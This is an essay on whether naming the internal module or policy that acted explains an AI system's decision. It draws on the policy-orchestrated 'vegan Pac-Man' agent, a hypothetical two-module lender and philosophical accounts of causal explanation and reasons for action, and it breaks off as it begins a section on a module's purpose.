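# Does reporting which internal module acted explain an AI system's decision?

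## The question, and a game-playing agent that reports which policy is acting

Many AI systems consist of several parts, only some of which run at a given moment. A robot may have one learned skill for walking and another for climbing stairs, and some large language models send each fragment of text to a few small networks out of many. Another component chooses which part runs, and the system can record that choice. From the record, we can truthfully say that this part, rather than another, produced this output. Some researchers have offered such statements as explanations of what a system did. Whether they do explain it is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one. It also matters in practice because the law often requires decision-makers to give reasons to the people their decisions affect.

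An early and unusually clear case is the Pac-Man-playing agent in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). The agent switches between two separately learned policies during play. One collects as many points as it can, and the other follows a rule against eating the ghosts, which the researchers taught by example. The researchers called the agent interpretable because "we can see which policy is being applied in real time", but granted in the same sentence that the policies themselves "may not be directly interpretable".

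Early in the paper, they define transparency, or interpretability, as "being able to see why the system made the choices it did". This is a higher standard than seeing which part of the system made a choice, which is what they offer as evidence that their agent is transparent. They criticized an earlier system by Wu and Lin on the same grounds. It also learned ethical conduct from examples, but because it kept only one policy, they wrote, "it has no transparency", which implies that a system becomes transparent by having parts that an observer can name.

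Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) make a similar suggestion in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They describe agents in which a high-level controller assigns subtasks to low-level controllers, and they remark that the signal for the current subtask "could be utilized as explanation". The Pac-Man agent is worth examining in detail because it is tiny by present standards. We can write down nearly every part of it, and so check what a statement about the active part includes and omits.

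### The terms

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning used for this agent, a program learns its policy by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting towards the actions that bring more reward over time. A module is any part of a system that an engineer can switch in or out. The Pac-Man agent's two modules are both policies. A router is the component that chooses which module acts. Noothigattu and colleagues call theirs an orchestrator, and other papers use "gate" or "controller".

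A module report truthfully states only which module was active when the system produced a given action. For this agent, the report would be "constraint policy" or "reward policy" at each step of the game. We have no reason to doubt it, since it is just the value of the variable the router uses to hand over control, so the dispute is about how much information it contains.

An explanation of an action is a true answer to why it happened. A reason, here, is a consideration that counts for or against an action. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, illustrate this with a familiar case from moral philosophy, in which someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner passes a drowning child on the way. The child's danger is a reason to stop, and it outweighs the promise. But the promise is still a reason to go on to dinner, and it can still explain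 why the rescuer feels the need to apologise afterwards. Reasons therefore come in several kinds and have weights, and they remain reasons even when outweighed.

A justification shows that an action was good or permitted, whatever process produced it. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish this from an explanation by quoting a survey by Biran and Cotton, which says that a justification shows why a decision was good but "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". Suppose a program moves at random and happens to step away from a ghost that it ought to spare. The move is justified because it spares the ghost, but the explanation for it is that the program chose it at random.

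Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Qing and colleagues call it fidelity and list it among the objective tests of an explanation. A module report does well on this test, but an entirely faithful statement can still leave out most of what happened.

### How the agent works

The maze holds 97 dots, two ghosts and two capsules. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, loses 500 for colliding with a ghost, which ends the game, and loses 1 point at every step. Eating a capsule turns the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. With two capsules and two ghosts, Pac-Man can eat a ghost at most four times, so Noothigattu and colleagues put the maximum score at 2170 points: 970 for dots, 500 for winning and 800 for ghosts, minus at least 100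 for steps. A player who never eats a ghost can reach 1370.

For the demonstration, the researchers declared eating ghosts undesirable. The agent had to learn this rule from examples of play, because the researchers did not program it in. Later papers call the variant "vegan Pac-Man".

The reward-maximising policy is trained on the game's own points using Q-learning, an ordinary reinforcement learning method. Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each available move, with later rewards counting for less. Here the estimate is a weighted sum of a few features, such as whether the move will eat a dot, how far away the next dot is, and how close the nearest scared and unscared ghosts are. Training adjusts the weights, and the finished policy makes the move with the highest estimate. Over 100 games it averaged 1675.86 points, and its best score was 2144, close to the maximum.

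The constraint policy took more work because it had to come from demonstrations. The researchers would have preferred human players but generated the examples by machine. They trained a demonstrator on the usual points plus an extra penalty of 1000 for eating a ghost, then made it take a random action at 3% of its steps to imitate human error. They collected 100 demonstrations of mostly careful play.

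They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain observed behaviour, to these demonstrations. They assumed that the hidden reward was a weighted sum of four events: eating a dot, winning, eating a ghost and losing. The algorithm tries out weights, finds the best policy for them, and compares how often the four events occur under that policy and in the demonstrations. It returns several candidate sets of weights. Abbeel and Ng, who devised it, leave the designer to pick one by looking at how the resulting policies behave, so a person makes this judgment before the router exists. The table below gives the weights that Noothigattu and colleagues report. The last column rescales them to the overall size of the game's own rewards, as the researchers did before using them; the rounded figures there are calculated from the reported weights.

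| Event | Game's own reward | Weight learned from the demonstrations (thousandths) | Learned weight, rescaled (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.84 | +3 |
| Winning the game | +500 | +55.07 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −970.59 | −930 |
| Losing the game | −500 | −234.34 | −225 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on these new rewards then produced the constraint policy. Over 100 games, it averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1370 points.

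The method worked, but the table also shows that "constraint policy" is a loose name. The learned rewards are strongly negative for eating a ghost, but they are still positive for eating dots and winning, and negative for losing. This is the centre of Knoks and Slavkovik's criticism. They argue that behaviour can be called moral only by reference to a reward function that represents morality and nothing else, and these rewards mix game points with intended moral penalties. They conclude that the design gives no principled basis for calling either the policy or its behaviour moral. They acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues never use the label "ethical policy", though Noothigattu and colleagues seem to imply it. Even if one rejects the strict demand for a separate moral reward, the module still does several jobs and is named after only one of them.

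A second reason for caution about reading motives off the learned weights is that different rewards can lead to much the same play, so weights that reproduce the play may not match what the player was pursuing. The researchers checked their procedure on 100 games by the reward-maximising policy, whose true rewards they knew. The recovered weights were +2.44, +138.80, +282.49 and −949.17 thousandths, in the order of the table. The researchers judged these almost equivalent to the true rewards in terms of the best policy they lead to. But the individual weights are some way off. They put eating a ghost above winning the game, although the true reward for winning is two and a half times as large.

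Noothigattu and colleagues give two reasons for keeping two policies even if the constraint policy already behaves well. People who are good at showing what not to do may be poor at showing how to score, and demonstrations of some parts of a task are dangerous or costly to collect. An agent that learns when to use each policy might therefore outperform the people who demonstrated the task. The researchers also considered combining the two aims earlier, by adding the two sets of rewards together or pooling two sets of demonstrations, and then training one policy on the result. They chose to combine finished policies instead, citing interpretability.

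Their router is a contextual bandit, a name that comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) describes a problem in which, each round, an agent sees some information about the situation, called the context, and chooses one of several options, called arms. It then learns the reward for only the arm it chose. Over many rounds, it tries to learn which arm gives the highest reward in each context. In the Pac-Man agent, the arms are the two policies, and the context consists of a constant 1, which serves as a bias term, and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost.

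For each policy, the router keeps an estimate of how the payoff depends on the context and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. At every training step, it randomly draws one plausible version of each estimate, selects the policy whose version predicts the higher payoff, and updates based on the result. Only one number in the context varies, the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so each estimate is a straight line in that distance. Two distinct straight lines cross at most once. Apart from the random draws, the router can therefore learn at most a single cut-off distance at which to switch policies.

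What counts as a payoff depends on a number that a person chooses. The router's training reward is

r = λ(c + γC) + (1 − λ)(g + γG)

Here g is the game reward for the step just taken, and c is the reward for the same step under the weights learned from the demonstrations. G is the reward policy's estimate of the long-run value of the position that the step leads to, C is the constraint policy's estimate of the same value, and γ discounts future value. The researchers included the long-run values because a step that looks harmless can still lead to a bad position. The parameter λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two policies. The router always plays the reward policy at λ = 0 and the constraint policy at λ = 1.

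### What the agent did

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the router for 100 games at each of many values of λ and tested each version on another 100. As λ increased, the agent switched abruptly from greedy play to careful play. At values up to 0.215 it ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none.

A rough calculation shows why a threshold should fall in this region. Eating a ghost adds 200 points to the game score and subtracts about 930 from the rescaled constraint rewards. For the immediate step alone, the two balance when 930λ equals 200(1 − λ), which puts λ at about 0.18. Below that value, eating a ghost is a net gain under the router's weighting, and above it, a net loss. The long-run terms presumably account for the remaining distance to 0.22. A small change in one setting therefore reverses how the agent treats ghosts without changing either policy.

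For moderate values of λ, the router settled into a regular pattern. It used the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and switched back when the timer ran out. The researchers found this intuitive, because Pac-Man can break the rule only when a ghost is scared. The agent can pursue reward freely the rest of the time, but it is safer to use the constraint policy when there are scared ghosts in the maze.

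This pattern bears on a stronger claim in the paper than the one about seeing the active policy. Noothigattu and colleagues write that an orchestrator helps identify the policy in play "and also the reason for which it is being chosen", provided that the orchestrator is itself interpretable, as they say theirs is. A router with two inputs and a handful of weights is about as easy to interpret as a learned component can be. An engineer can print the weights, put in the current distance, and see which policy scores higher. This explains, in a perfectly good sense of "why", why the constraint policy was acting. The engineer can also change the distance to see what would have made the router choose differently.

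The router's legibility comes from its weights and inputs, which a module report doesn't contain, so the stronger claim supports publishing more than a module report. The legibility also depends on the router staying small. The researchers say they deliberately limited the context to two numbers to show the switching behaviour, and that one could use a far richer context. A router with hundreds of inputs, or one that is itself a deep neural network, would still yield a module report at every step, but the claim about reasons would no longer apply. The remark about being safe when ghosts are scared is the researchers' own explanation of why the pattern is sensible. It may well be correct, but the router represents only a distance and a history of payoffs, not a rule about ghosts.

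### What later work did with it

The 2018 agent is now outdated as a way of getting a program to keep a rule. The same team published a shorter version as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), with the same scores and the same claim that one knows "exactly which policy is being played at each time". It specifies that the regular switching appears for moderate values of λ above the threshold. Policy orchestration had at least one direct successor, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), which based an orchestrator on a psychological theory of how people choose between options, including how they depart from strict rationality, so that the agent would balance its aims more as a person does.

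The game stayed in use longer than the architecture. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which encodes the rules of vegan and "vegetarian" Pac-Man in a logic programming language, credits the orchestration work with introducing the vegan case. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) obtained the vegan behaviour from a single policy trained on both objectives together. That agent has no modules to switch between, so it would have no transparency by the standard that Noothigattu and colleagues applied to Wu and Lin. But it works from an explicit system of norms about "benevolence" that a reader can inspect, and the orchestrated agent has no such system.

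The most pointed response came from Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. They praised the orchestrated agent for combining compliance with skilled play, but objected that it "does not provide justifications for the choices made" and doubted that it would stay transparent under a more complex set of norms. Their alternative puts a supervisor between the game and the policy. The supervisor stores the rule "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" as a formula in a logic of obligations. Before each move, it removes the options that would break the rule, and the policy picks the best of the rest. If every move would break the rule, the supervisor selects the least bad one and records the positions of all the characters and the available moves.

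In the same maze, over 1000 games, agents with this arrangement ate an average of 0.02 or 0.043 ghosts per game, depending on the policy underneath, and scored an average of 1216.67 and 1209.86 points respectively. Under its constraint policy, the orchestrated agent averaged 0.03 ghosts and 1268.52 points. The two approaches produced similar behaviour but different records. From the stored cases, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues found that the vast majority of violations had the same cause: scared ghosts closed in on Pac-Man from both sides and left no lawful move. A module report for those moments would have read "constraint policy", the same as for the thousands of moves where nothing went wrong.

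More recent work uses explicit norms in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the simple weighted sums. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) specify what violates each norm and penalize each violation during training. Their vegan agents broke the rule 0.0089 or 0.0048 times per game, depending on the learning algorithm. They compare this with 0.03 for the orchestrated agent, but note that the older maze was larger and made ghosts easier to avoid. Their agents also handle norms that conflict and norms that apply only after another norm has been broken, neither of which was attempted with the two-policy design.

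This shows that the researchers who adopted the vegan game looked for transparency in the norms, and in records of how particular moves related to those norms, more than in which module was acting. It doesn't settle whether a module report explains anything.

### Four questions about one move

Suppose that the agent is running with λ at 0.4, the value behind the video that Noothigattu and colleagues released. Pac-Man has just eaten a capsule. Both ghosts are scared, and one of them is three squares to the east. There are dots in both directions. Pac-Man turns west, and the module report for that step reads "constraint policy". Someone who watches the game and wants to understand the turn could ask four different things:

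1. Which policy acted?
2. Why that policy and not the other?
3. Why did that policy turn west, when other moves were open to it?
4. Who set λ, and why at that value?

The module report fully answers which policy acted, with no risk of error. If the agent had eaten the ghost, an engineer would know from the report which of the two separately trained components to examine first, a starting point that a single-policy agent doesn't offer.

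The router chose the constraint policy based on the distance to the nearest scared ghost and the weights that turn this distance into two expected payoffs. The stronger claim of Noothigattu and colleagues applies to this choice, and it holds for their small router. But to explain the choice, an observer needs the weights, or at least the rule they amount to, in addition to the report. Once the observer knows the rule, the report adds little. The router plays the constraint policy whenever a ghost is scared and the reward policy at all other times, so "constraint policy" carries the same information as "a ghost is scared", which anyone can see on the screen.

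Naming the policy that acted does not by itself explain why it chose one move over another, because the name is the same for every move. When Pac-Man turned west under the constraint policy, he may have been sparing the ghost to the east, as the policy's name suggests. But the policy is also rewarded for eating dots and clearing the maze, so he may have turned because the nearest dot lay to the west. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the values the policy assigned to each available move and see which features of the situation made the difference. That would take only a few minutes for this agent, because its estimates are simple weighted sums. The concession that policies "may not be directly interpretable" matters far more when a policy is a large neural network.

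The answer to the question about λ lies outside the program. A user chooses the value, as both versions of the paper state, and the researchers leave it to future work to see whether an agent could learn it from demonstrations. They report results across a range of values but give no argument for 0.4 over, say, 0.3 or 0.6. A demonstration hardly needs one, but outside a game the omission would be serious. This agent hunts ghosts at 0.21 and spares them at 0.22 or a little more, so whoever sets the number decides the one matter on which the two policies were meant to differ. Any reasons for that decision would be known to that person or recorded in their files, and the router's log would not include them even if it recorded every step of every game.

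## When naming the part that acted explains the action

Someone could grant that "constraint policy" leaves most questions about Pac-Man's turn open and still hold that it explains the turn. The argument for this is short:

1. To explain an event is to give information about its causes.
2. The module that was active when a system acted is one of the causes of the action.
3. So naming the active module explains the action.

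The argument is valid, or nearly so. Whether its conclusion is useful depends on how much information an explanation needs and on what makes a module a cause. Philosophers of science have written about both questions for decades, with events like car crashes and famines in mind, and much of their work also applies to software.

A hypothetical lender's system has two modules, A and B, and a router that sends each loan application to one of them. The lender refuses an application, and the applicant learns only that module B handled it.

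### Any information about causes, or the right information

The premise about explanation comes almost word for word from the philosopher David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986). Its main thesis is that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". A car crash might be caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has earlier causes of its own. Nobody could state the whole history, so every explanation is partial. An explainer can name one cause, trace a chain of them, describe the kind of process at work without knowing its details, or rule something out. For example, if a CIA man was present when a dignitary dropped dead, being told that his presence was "just coincidence" helps explain the death, because it rules out a plot.

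By this standard "module B" counts as an explanation, but so does almost any true remark about the history of the refusal. Lewis declines to say when information becomes too thin to count as an explanation. He lists ways an explanation can be bad instead, and several apply to the lender's report. The report is true but weak if B refuses people on any of a hundred grounds. Those grounds may also be very unlike one another (low income, a missing document, suspected fraud), which Lewis treats as a further fault. An engineer who knows the router's rule may learn nothing from the report, like the Pac-Man spectator who could already see that a ghost was scared. And the applicant may have wanted to know about a different part of the history.

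Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that citing a cause isn't enough to explain an event. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event depends on the question. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock food. Lipton attributes this to the different contrasts they have in mind. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

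Miller's 2019 survey of what people look for in an explanation has influenced researchers who want AI systems to explain themselves. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, take from it that an explanation is a kind of conversation, in which the explainer should give neither more nor less than the question needs, and that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. They applied these ideas in a program that explains the choices of an agent that schedules hospital nurses. The agent incurs 3 penalty points for ignoring a nurse's preference, and 5 points plus the shortfall for understaffing a shift. When a user asks about an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and looks for the penalties that would have followed. It then answers in the form "because otherwise this bad thing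 would have happened". The answer "the scheduler did it" would also be true, but it would not tell the user why the scheduler made that assignment.

Our applicant presumably wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her. If B approves a fair number of applications, "because B handled it" is a poor answer, since B would have been involved in an approval too. Lewis restricts answers to contrastive questions in the same way. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, he could cite the invitation from Monash University, but not his liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains, which would equally have explained a visit to Oxford. Lipton gives the example of a car that emits black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run, so an owner who removed one of them might only stop the engine. An engineer who responds to a bad refusal by switching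 off B could make the same mistake.

She might instead compare herself with a neighbour whom the lender approved. Lipton shows that, for comparisons like this, Lewis's restriction accepts causes that don't explain the difference. Suppose that Smith has developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones has not. Smith's syphilis satisfies the restriction because it caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's. But it does so even if Jones also has syphilis, and then it doesn't explain why only Smith developed paresis. Lipton therefore requires a cause that has no counterpart in the other case. If the neighbour's application also went through module B, naming B doesn't explain why the two applications had different outcomes. If it went through A, the module may explain the difference, but the applications probably differed in other ways too, and Lipton leaves open what to say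 when there are several differences.

### The swap test

Lipton observes that we would ideally compare a case with itself, such as Smith as he is and Smith as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe the second Smith, so we compare Smith with Jones instead. With software, we can often make the ideal comparison. An engineer can override the router and run the same application through A instead of B. The choice of module made a difference to the refusal if A approves the application, and made none if A also refuses it.

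The theory behind this swap test comes from Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000). For Woodward, a good explanation lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The gas law, for example, tells us what pressure to expect in a heated container and what the pressure would have been at another temperature. The dependence has to hold under an intervention, a change to one variable that can affect the other only through the first. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather, but fixing the needle at a randomly chosen position would not change whether a storm comes.

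The choice of module can be correlated with refusal without causing it, as a barometer reading is with a storm. If a router sends weak applications to module B, B will refuse a larger share than module A even when both apply the same rule, because the weakness of the application drives both the routing and the refusal. Overriding the router and assigning applications regardless of their content tests whether the choice of module itself affects the decision.

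Woodward also discusses an example from Wesley Salmon, in which Mr Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so we can deduce that Jones won't. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain why Jones doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without the pills either. Similarly, the lender may have a record of B refusing every applicant with an unpaid loan. If A also refuses all of them, telling one of these applicants that B made the decision doesn't explain the refusal, because A would have refused them too.

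Woodward's definition requires a swap to change the module and nothing else that bears on the decision. In some systems the router also prepares the input, so A might receive fewer fields than B, and the missing fields could change the outcome. A swap can also mislead by giving a module a case very different from those it learned from. If A has only dealt with mortgages, its approval of a credit card application shows that the choice of module mattered, but not that any sensible alternative would have approved. If a module's output varies at random, the engineer has to repeat both runs and compare the approval rates.

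Suppose now that A would have refused the application if B had not. On the simplest counterfactual account, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first, so B does not seem to have caused the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* records that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any analysis this simple. One problem is backup causes such as A. Lewis's *Causation* (1973) separates genuine causes from "preempted" potential ones, and A is preempted here because B refused the application first. Woodward expressly sets such cases aside.

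So the active module can be a cause of the decision even when swapping it for another would not change the outcome. B's computation produced the refusal, even though A would have refused too. Knowing that B acted matters to an engineer looking for a fault, because B may have refused because of a corrupted data field, while A would have refused because of low income. But it doesn't tell the applicant what would have got her the loan.

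### How much the report narrows things down

The swap test concerns one case. A different measure covers many cases at once: how much less uncertain about the outcome does someone become on learning which module acted? Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the chance of refusal is p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

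Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications. Module A handles 600 and refuses 240 of them, or 40%. Module B handles 400 and also refuses 240, or 60%. Before the report, an applicant's chance of refusal is therefore 48%, and the uncertainty about the outcome, H(0.48), is about 1.00 bit. Learning that B acted raises the chance to 60%, and learning that A acted lowers it to 40%. Either way 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain, because H(0.4) and H(0.6) are equal, so the report removes only about 0.03 bits. Nearly all of the difference between refused and approved applicants comes from their applications and what the modules do with them.

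The result is very different if B refuses everyone. The table compares the original lender with three variants, each with 1.00 bit of uncertainty before the report.

| Lender | Refusals by A | Refusals by B | Uncertainty removed by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 240 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 0.03 bits |
| B always refuses | 80 of 600 | 400 of 400 | 0.66 bits |
| B always refuses, A always approves | 0 of 520 | 480 of 480 | 1.00 bit |
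| A and B apply opposite rules | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0 bits |

The figure of 0.66 bits is an average over all applicants. Applicants who learn that B has their application have no uncertainty left, because B always refuses.

This measure and the swap test can give opposite results. The original lender's figures don't show whether the module mattered to anybody. If A and B share a rule and the router sends weaker applications to B, swapping the modules would change no decisions. If the router assigns applications at random, A would have refused about 160 of the 400 that B handled, so at least 80 of the 240 people whom B refused would have got their loans from A. All 240 would have got them if A would have refused exactly the 160 people whom B approved. Under random assignment, then, the chance that the module made the difference for any one of these 240 people is somewhere between one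 in three and certainty. Finding out whether it did for a particular person requires running that person's application through A.

The lender with opposite rules is the reverse case. Suppose module A grants only large loans and module B only small ones, the router ignores the loan amount, and half of each module's applicants want a large loan. Each module then refuses half of its applicants, so the report alone doesn't help predict refusal. Yet sending each application to the other module would reverse every decision, and if we also know the loan size, we can tell the outcome from the report.

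Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, found a similar gap in an experiment at DeepMind. They trained an agent to search virtual rooms for ducks with made-up names, and trained a decoder to translate the agent's memory into a report of which duck was where. They measured correlational faithfulness by how well the report matched the room the agent visited next. To measure causal faithfulness, they altered the report and checked whether the agent went to the room it now indicated. An ordinary decoder did about as well as their own method on the correlational test, but it could not pass the causal one because the agent never used its output. Feeding the output back into the agent barely helped, since the agent's memory already held the same information. Altered reports reliably changed where agents went only when the researchers trained the agents to rely on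 the reports.

A module report has an advantage over such a decoder because the system uses the recorded value to choose which module takes control. Changing that value is therefore guaranteed to change which module runs, but it may not change the action.

### Opium and its dormitive virtue

The lender whose module A approves everyone and whose module B refuses everyone meets both tests. Swapping the modules would turn any refusal into an approval, and reporting which module acted removes all uncertainty about the decision. Yet "we refused you because your application went to the module that refuses applications" is an empty explanation. Molière mocked this kind of reasoning in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. Names like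 "strict module" and "safety expert" are just as empty when they only summarize what people have already seen the module do.

Lewis defends the doctor's remark as not quite empty, because it rules out at least one story, in which opium is inert and the merchants who sell it watch their customers and secretly give them a real sleeping drug. The true explanation must involve something about the opium. "Module B refused it" similarly rules out a clerk's override, a timeout, or a fraud check that stopped the application before it reached the router. We learn where the refusal came from, but very little about how it came about.

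Naming the module that acted explains more to someone who knows something about the module besides its outputs. In Lewis's example, calling Walt immune to smallpox means that he has some property that protects him, and saying that he has antibodies identifies that property. Another man, Milt, might be immune because of dormant antibody-makers, so "immune" can apply to people protected in different ways. Similarly, two "strict" modules could refuse people for different reasons, one because it learned from loans made in a recession and the other because it penalises missing documents. But if a loan applicant knows that module B takes in only repayment history, then hearing that B made the decision lets her rule out that it counted her income against her. The word "opioid" has likewise become more informative, and a pharmacologist who hears it today learns a good deal because it refers to drugs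 that act on particular receptors.

How much a division into modules explains also depends on how the work is divided. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, describes a way to explain what a system can do by what its parts can do and how they are organised. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks follow in the right order. Cummins argues that such an analysis becomes more interesting as the parts' abilities become simpler than the whole's and more different in kind, and as the organisation connecting the parts becomes more complex. Explaining the noise of the circulatory system as the combined noise of its organs ranks lowest by these criteria.

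Explaining a lender's refusals by pointing to a module that refuses is close to the noise example. The Pac-Man agent does a little better, but each of its policies can already play a whole game alone, so dividing the work between them removes little of the difficulty. A lender whose modules separately checked identity, estimated income and priced risk would score well, and the name of the module that stopped an application would show which step it failed. Even then, the analysis explains how the system can decide applications, but doesn't by itself explain why a particular application failed the income step.

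Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that an explanation has to describe the parts and activities that actually produce the result, and criticizes Cummins for sometimes writing as though any series of steps from input to output would do. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, for example, but most people don't multiply that way. Module reports meet half of this requirement. Engineers built the router and the modules, so nobody doubts that they exist or that control passed to B. The modules' labels, however, are open to doubt. Craver calls words such as "process" and "encode" filler terms when they stand for an activity that nobody has specified. They are harmless as open placeholders, but people who forget that they are placeholders have only an "illusion of understanding".

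Craver's main example shows how a filler term can become an explanation. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations that predicted the shape of the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre with great accuracy, but they insisted that this success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. For years afterwards, prominent scientists at biophysics meetings demanded that anyone using the word "channel" first declare that it implied nothing about mechanism. The word became explanatory once later researchers had isolated the channels, which are proteins in the cell membrane, and worked out how they open and close. "Risk module" could also become explanatory if someone does the corresponding work on the module. Experiments discussed later, which test whether modules do what their names suggest, give mixed grounds for hope.

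### The conditions for a partial explanation

On Lewis's theory, then, the argument for module reports succeeds, since a true report always gives some information about causes. To be a partial explanation in a sense that the person asking would care about, it has to meet stricter conditions:

1. Given the same input, another module that the router could have chosen would have produced the action that the person has in mind as the alternative.
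2. The report narrows down what happened for someone who already knows what this person knows.
3. The person knows something true about the module besides its outputs, such as what information it takes in, what it learned from, or how it computes its answer.

The report on Pac-Man's turn west may well fail the first condition, if the reward policy would also have turned west for the nearest dot. The original lender's report does poorly on the second condition unless the applicant can combine it with facts about her own application. A report that gives only a letter, such as "B", fails the third.

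A lender could meet all three by telling an applicant: "Module B refused your application. Module A would have approved it. Unlike A, module B ignores income from self-employment." A self-employed applicant would learn why she was refused, but not why the router chose B or whether ignoring such income is a good reason to refuse anyone. Only the first sentence is a module report. To add the second, the lender has to run her application through A, and to add the third, it has to find out how B works.

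## Whether a module's purpose can be a reason for what it did

The self-employed applicant who learns that module B ignores her kind of income knows what caused the refusal, but not yet whether anything counted in favour of it. A corroded wire can explain why a lift stopped between two floors without being a reason to stop there. Whether a module report can give a reason as well as a cause depends on what a reason is, and philosophers use the word in at least three senses.

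### Othello's reasons

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Alvarez and Way separate these uses with the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, and Othello has none, since Desdemona has been faithful. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts, which for Othello is Desdemona's supposed infidelity. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains the action, in this case that Othello believes her unfaithful. He doesn't weigh that fact, because he is thinking about what Desdemona did, not about his own beliefs.

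One consideration can fill more than one of these roles. A finance minister might introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to introduce it. But if she does it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, her motivating reason is not a good reason for the tax.

A report that only names the module that acted gives an explanatory reason at best. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could also count in favour of the action. The fact that module B was running could not count in favour of refusing a loan, any more than the fact that a particular clerk was on duty that day could.

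Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) might seem to support explaining a decision by reporting which module acted, because it argues that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. The argument relies on cases where someone has several reasons and acts on only one. In an example from Alvarez and Way, a person could vacuum the house early because there will be no time later, or because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person sees both as reasons to vacuum, so something else must make one of them the reason for doing it. Davidson's answer was that this reason caused the action. He took the cause to be a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude towards some end and a belief about how to reach it, and called the pair the agent's primary reason.

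Much of this is still disputed. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, blames Davidson's answer for some of the confusion about the subject and offers an account meant to give the agent's own reasons their proper role. Most philosophers now also reject the idea that reasons are mental states, since people usually deliberate about the world, not their own minds. But even if Davidson was right on every point, including that reasons are causes, it doesn't follow that every cause of an action is a reason for it. Alvarez and Way adapt an example from Warren Quinn in which someone turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so, and sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition causes and explains the action, but the person doesn't seem to be acting for a reason.

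### What a reason commits its giver to

When one person owes another a reason, it also matters that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports, as Schauer (2009) observes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe one to similar patients, though other reasons may outweigh it. When a boy suffocated under a sand pile and his parent sued, the California Supreme Court rejected the claim that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", a hazard likely to lure children, by explaining why sand piles in general don't count as one.

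Reasons are general, so giving one commits a person to applying it in other cases. Schauer compares this to promising. The commitment is presumptive, so a court can depart from its reason in a later case, but it has to explain why that case is different. In *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the United States Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce racial restrictions in property deeds because private discrimination becomes state action when the state enforces it. It later declined to apply this reason to wills or to trespass. Lawyers call such a decision "unprincipled", which suggests that the court never took its own reason very seriously. Each reason a court gives also limits its freedom in cases it can't yet foresee, and Schauer thinks this is why careful courts sometimes give narrow reasons or none.

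A lender that tells a rejected applicant "Module B handled your application" can approve the next applicant with the same income and history, through either module, without contradicting itself. But if the lender says "We do not count income from self-employment" and then counts such income for someone else, a self-employed applicant who finds out can object that it broke its own rule.

### The safety cut-out

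The best argument for module reports concerns modules that engineers trained for a purpose, and it starts from how people ordinarily explain artefacts. If someone asks why an empty kettle switched itself off, "that's the safety cut-out" is a good answer because people know what a cut-out is for. In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) propose explaining algorithms in much the same way, by stating the goals people made them to serve and measuring how far they achieve those goals.

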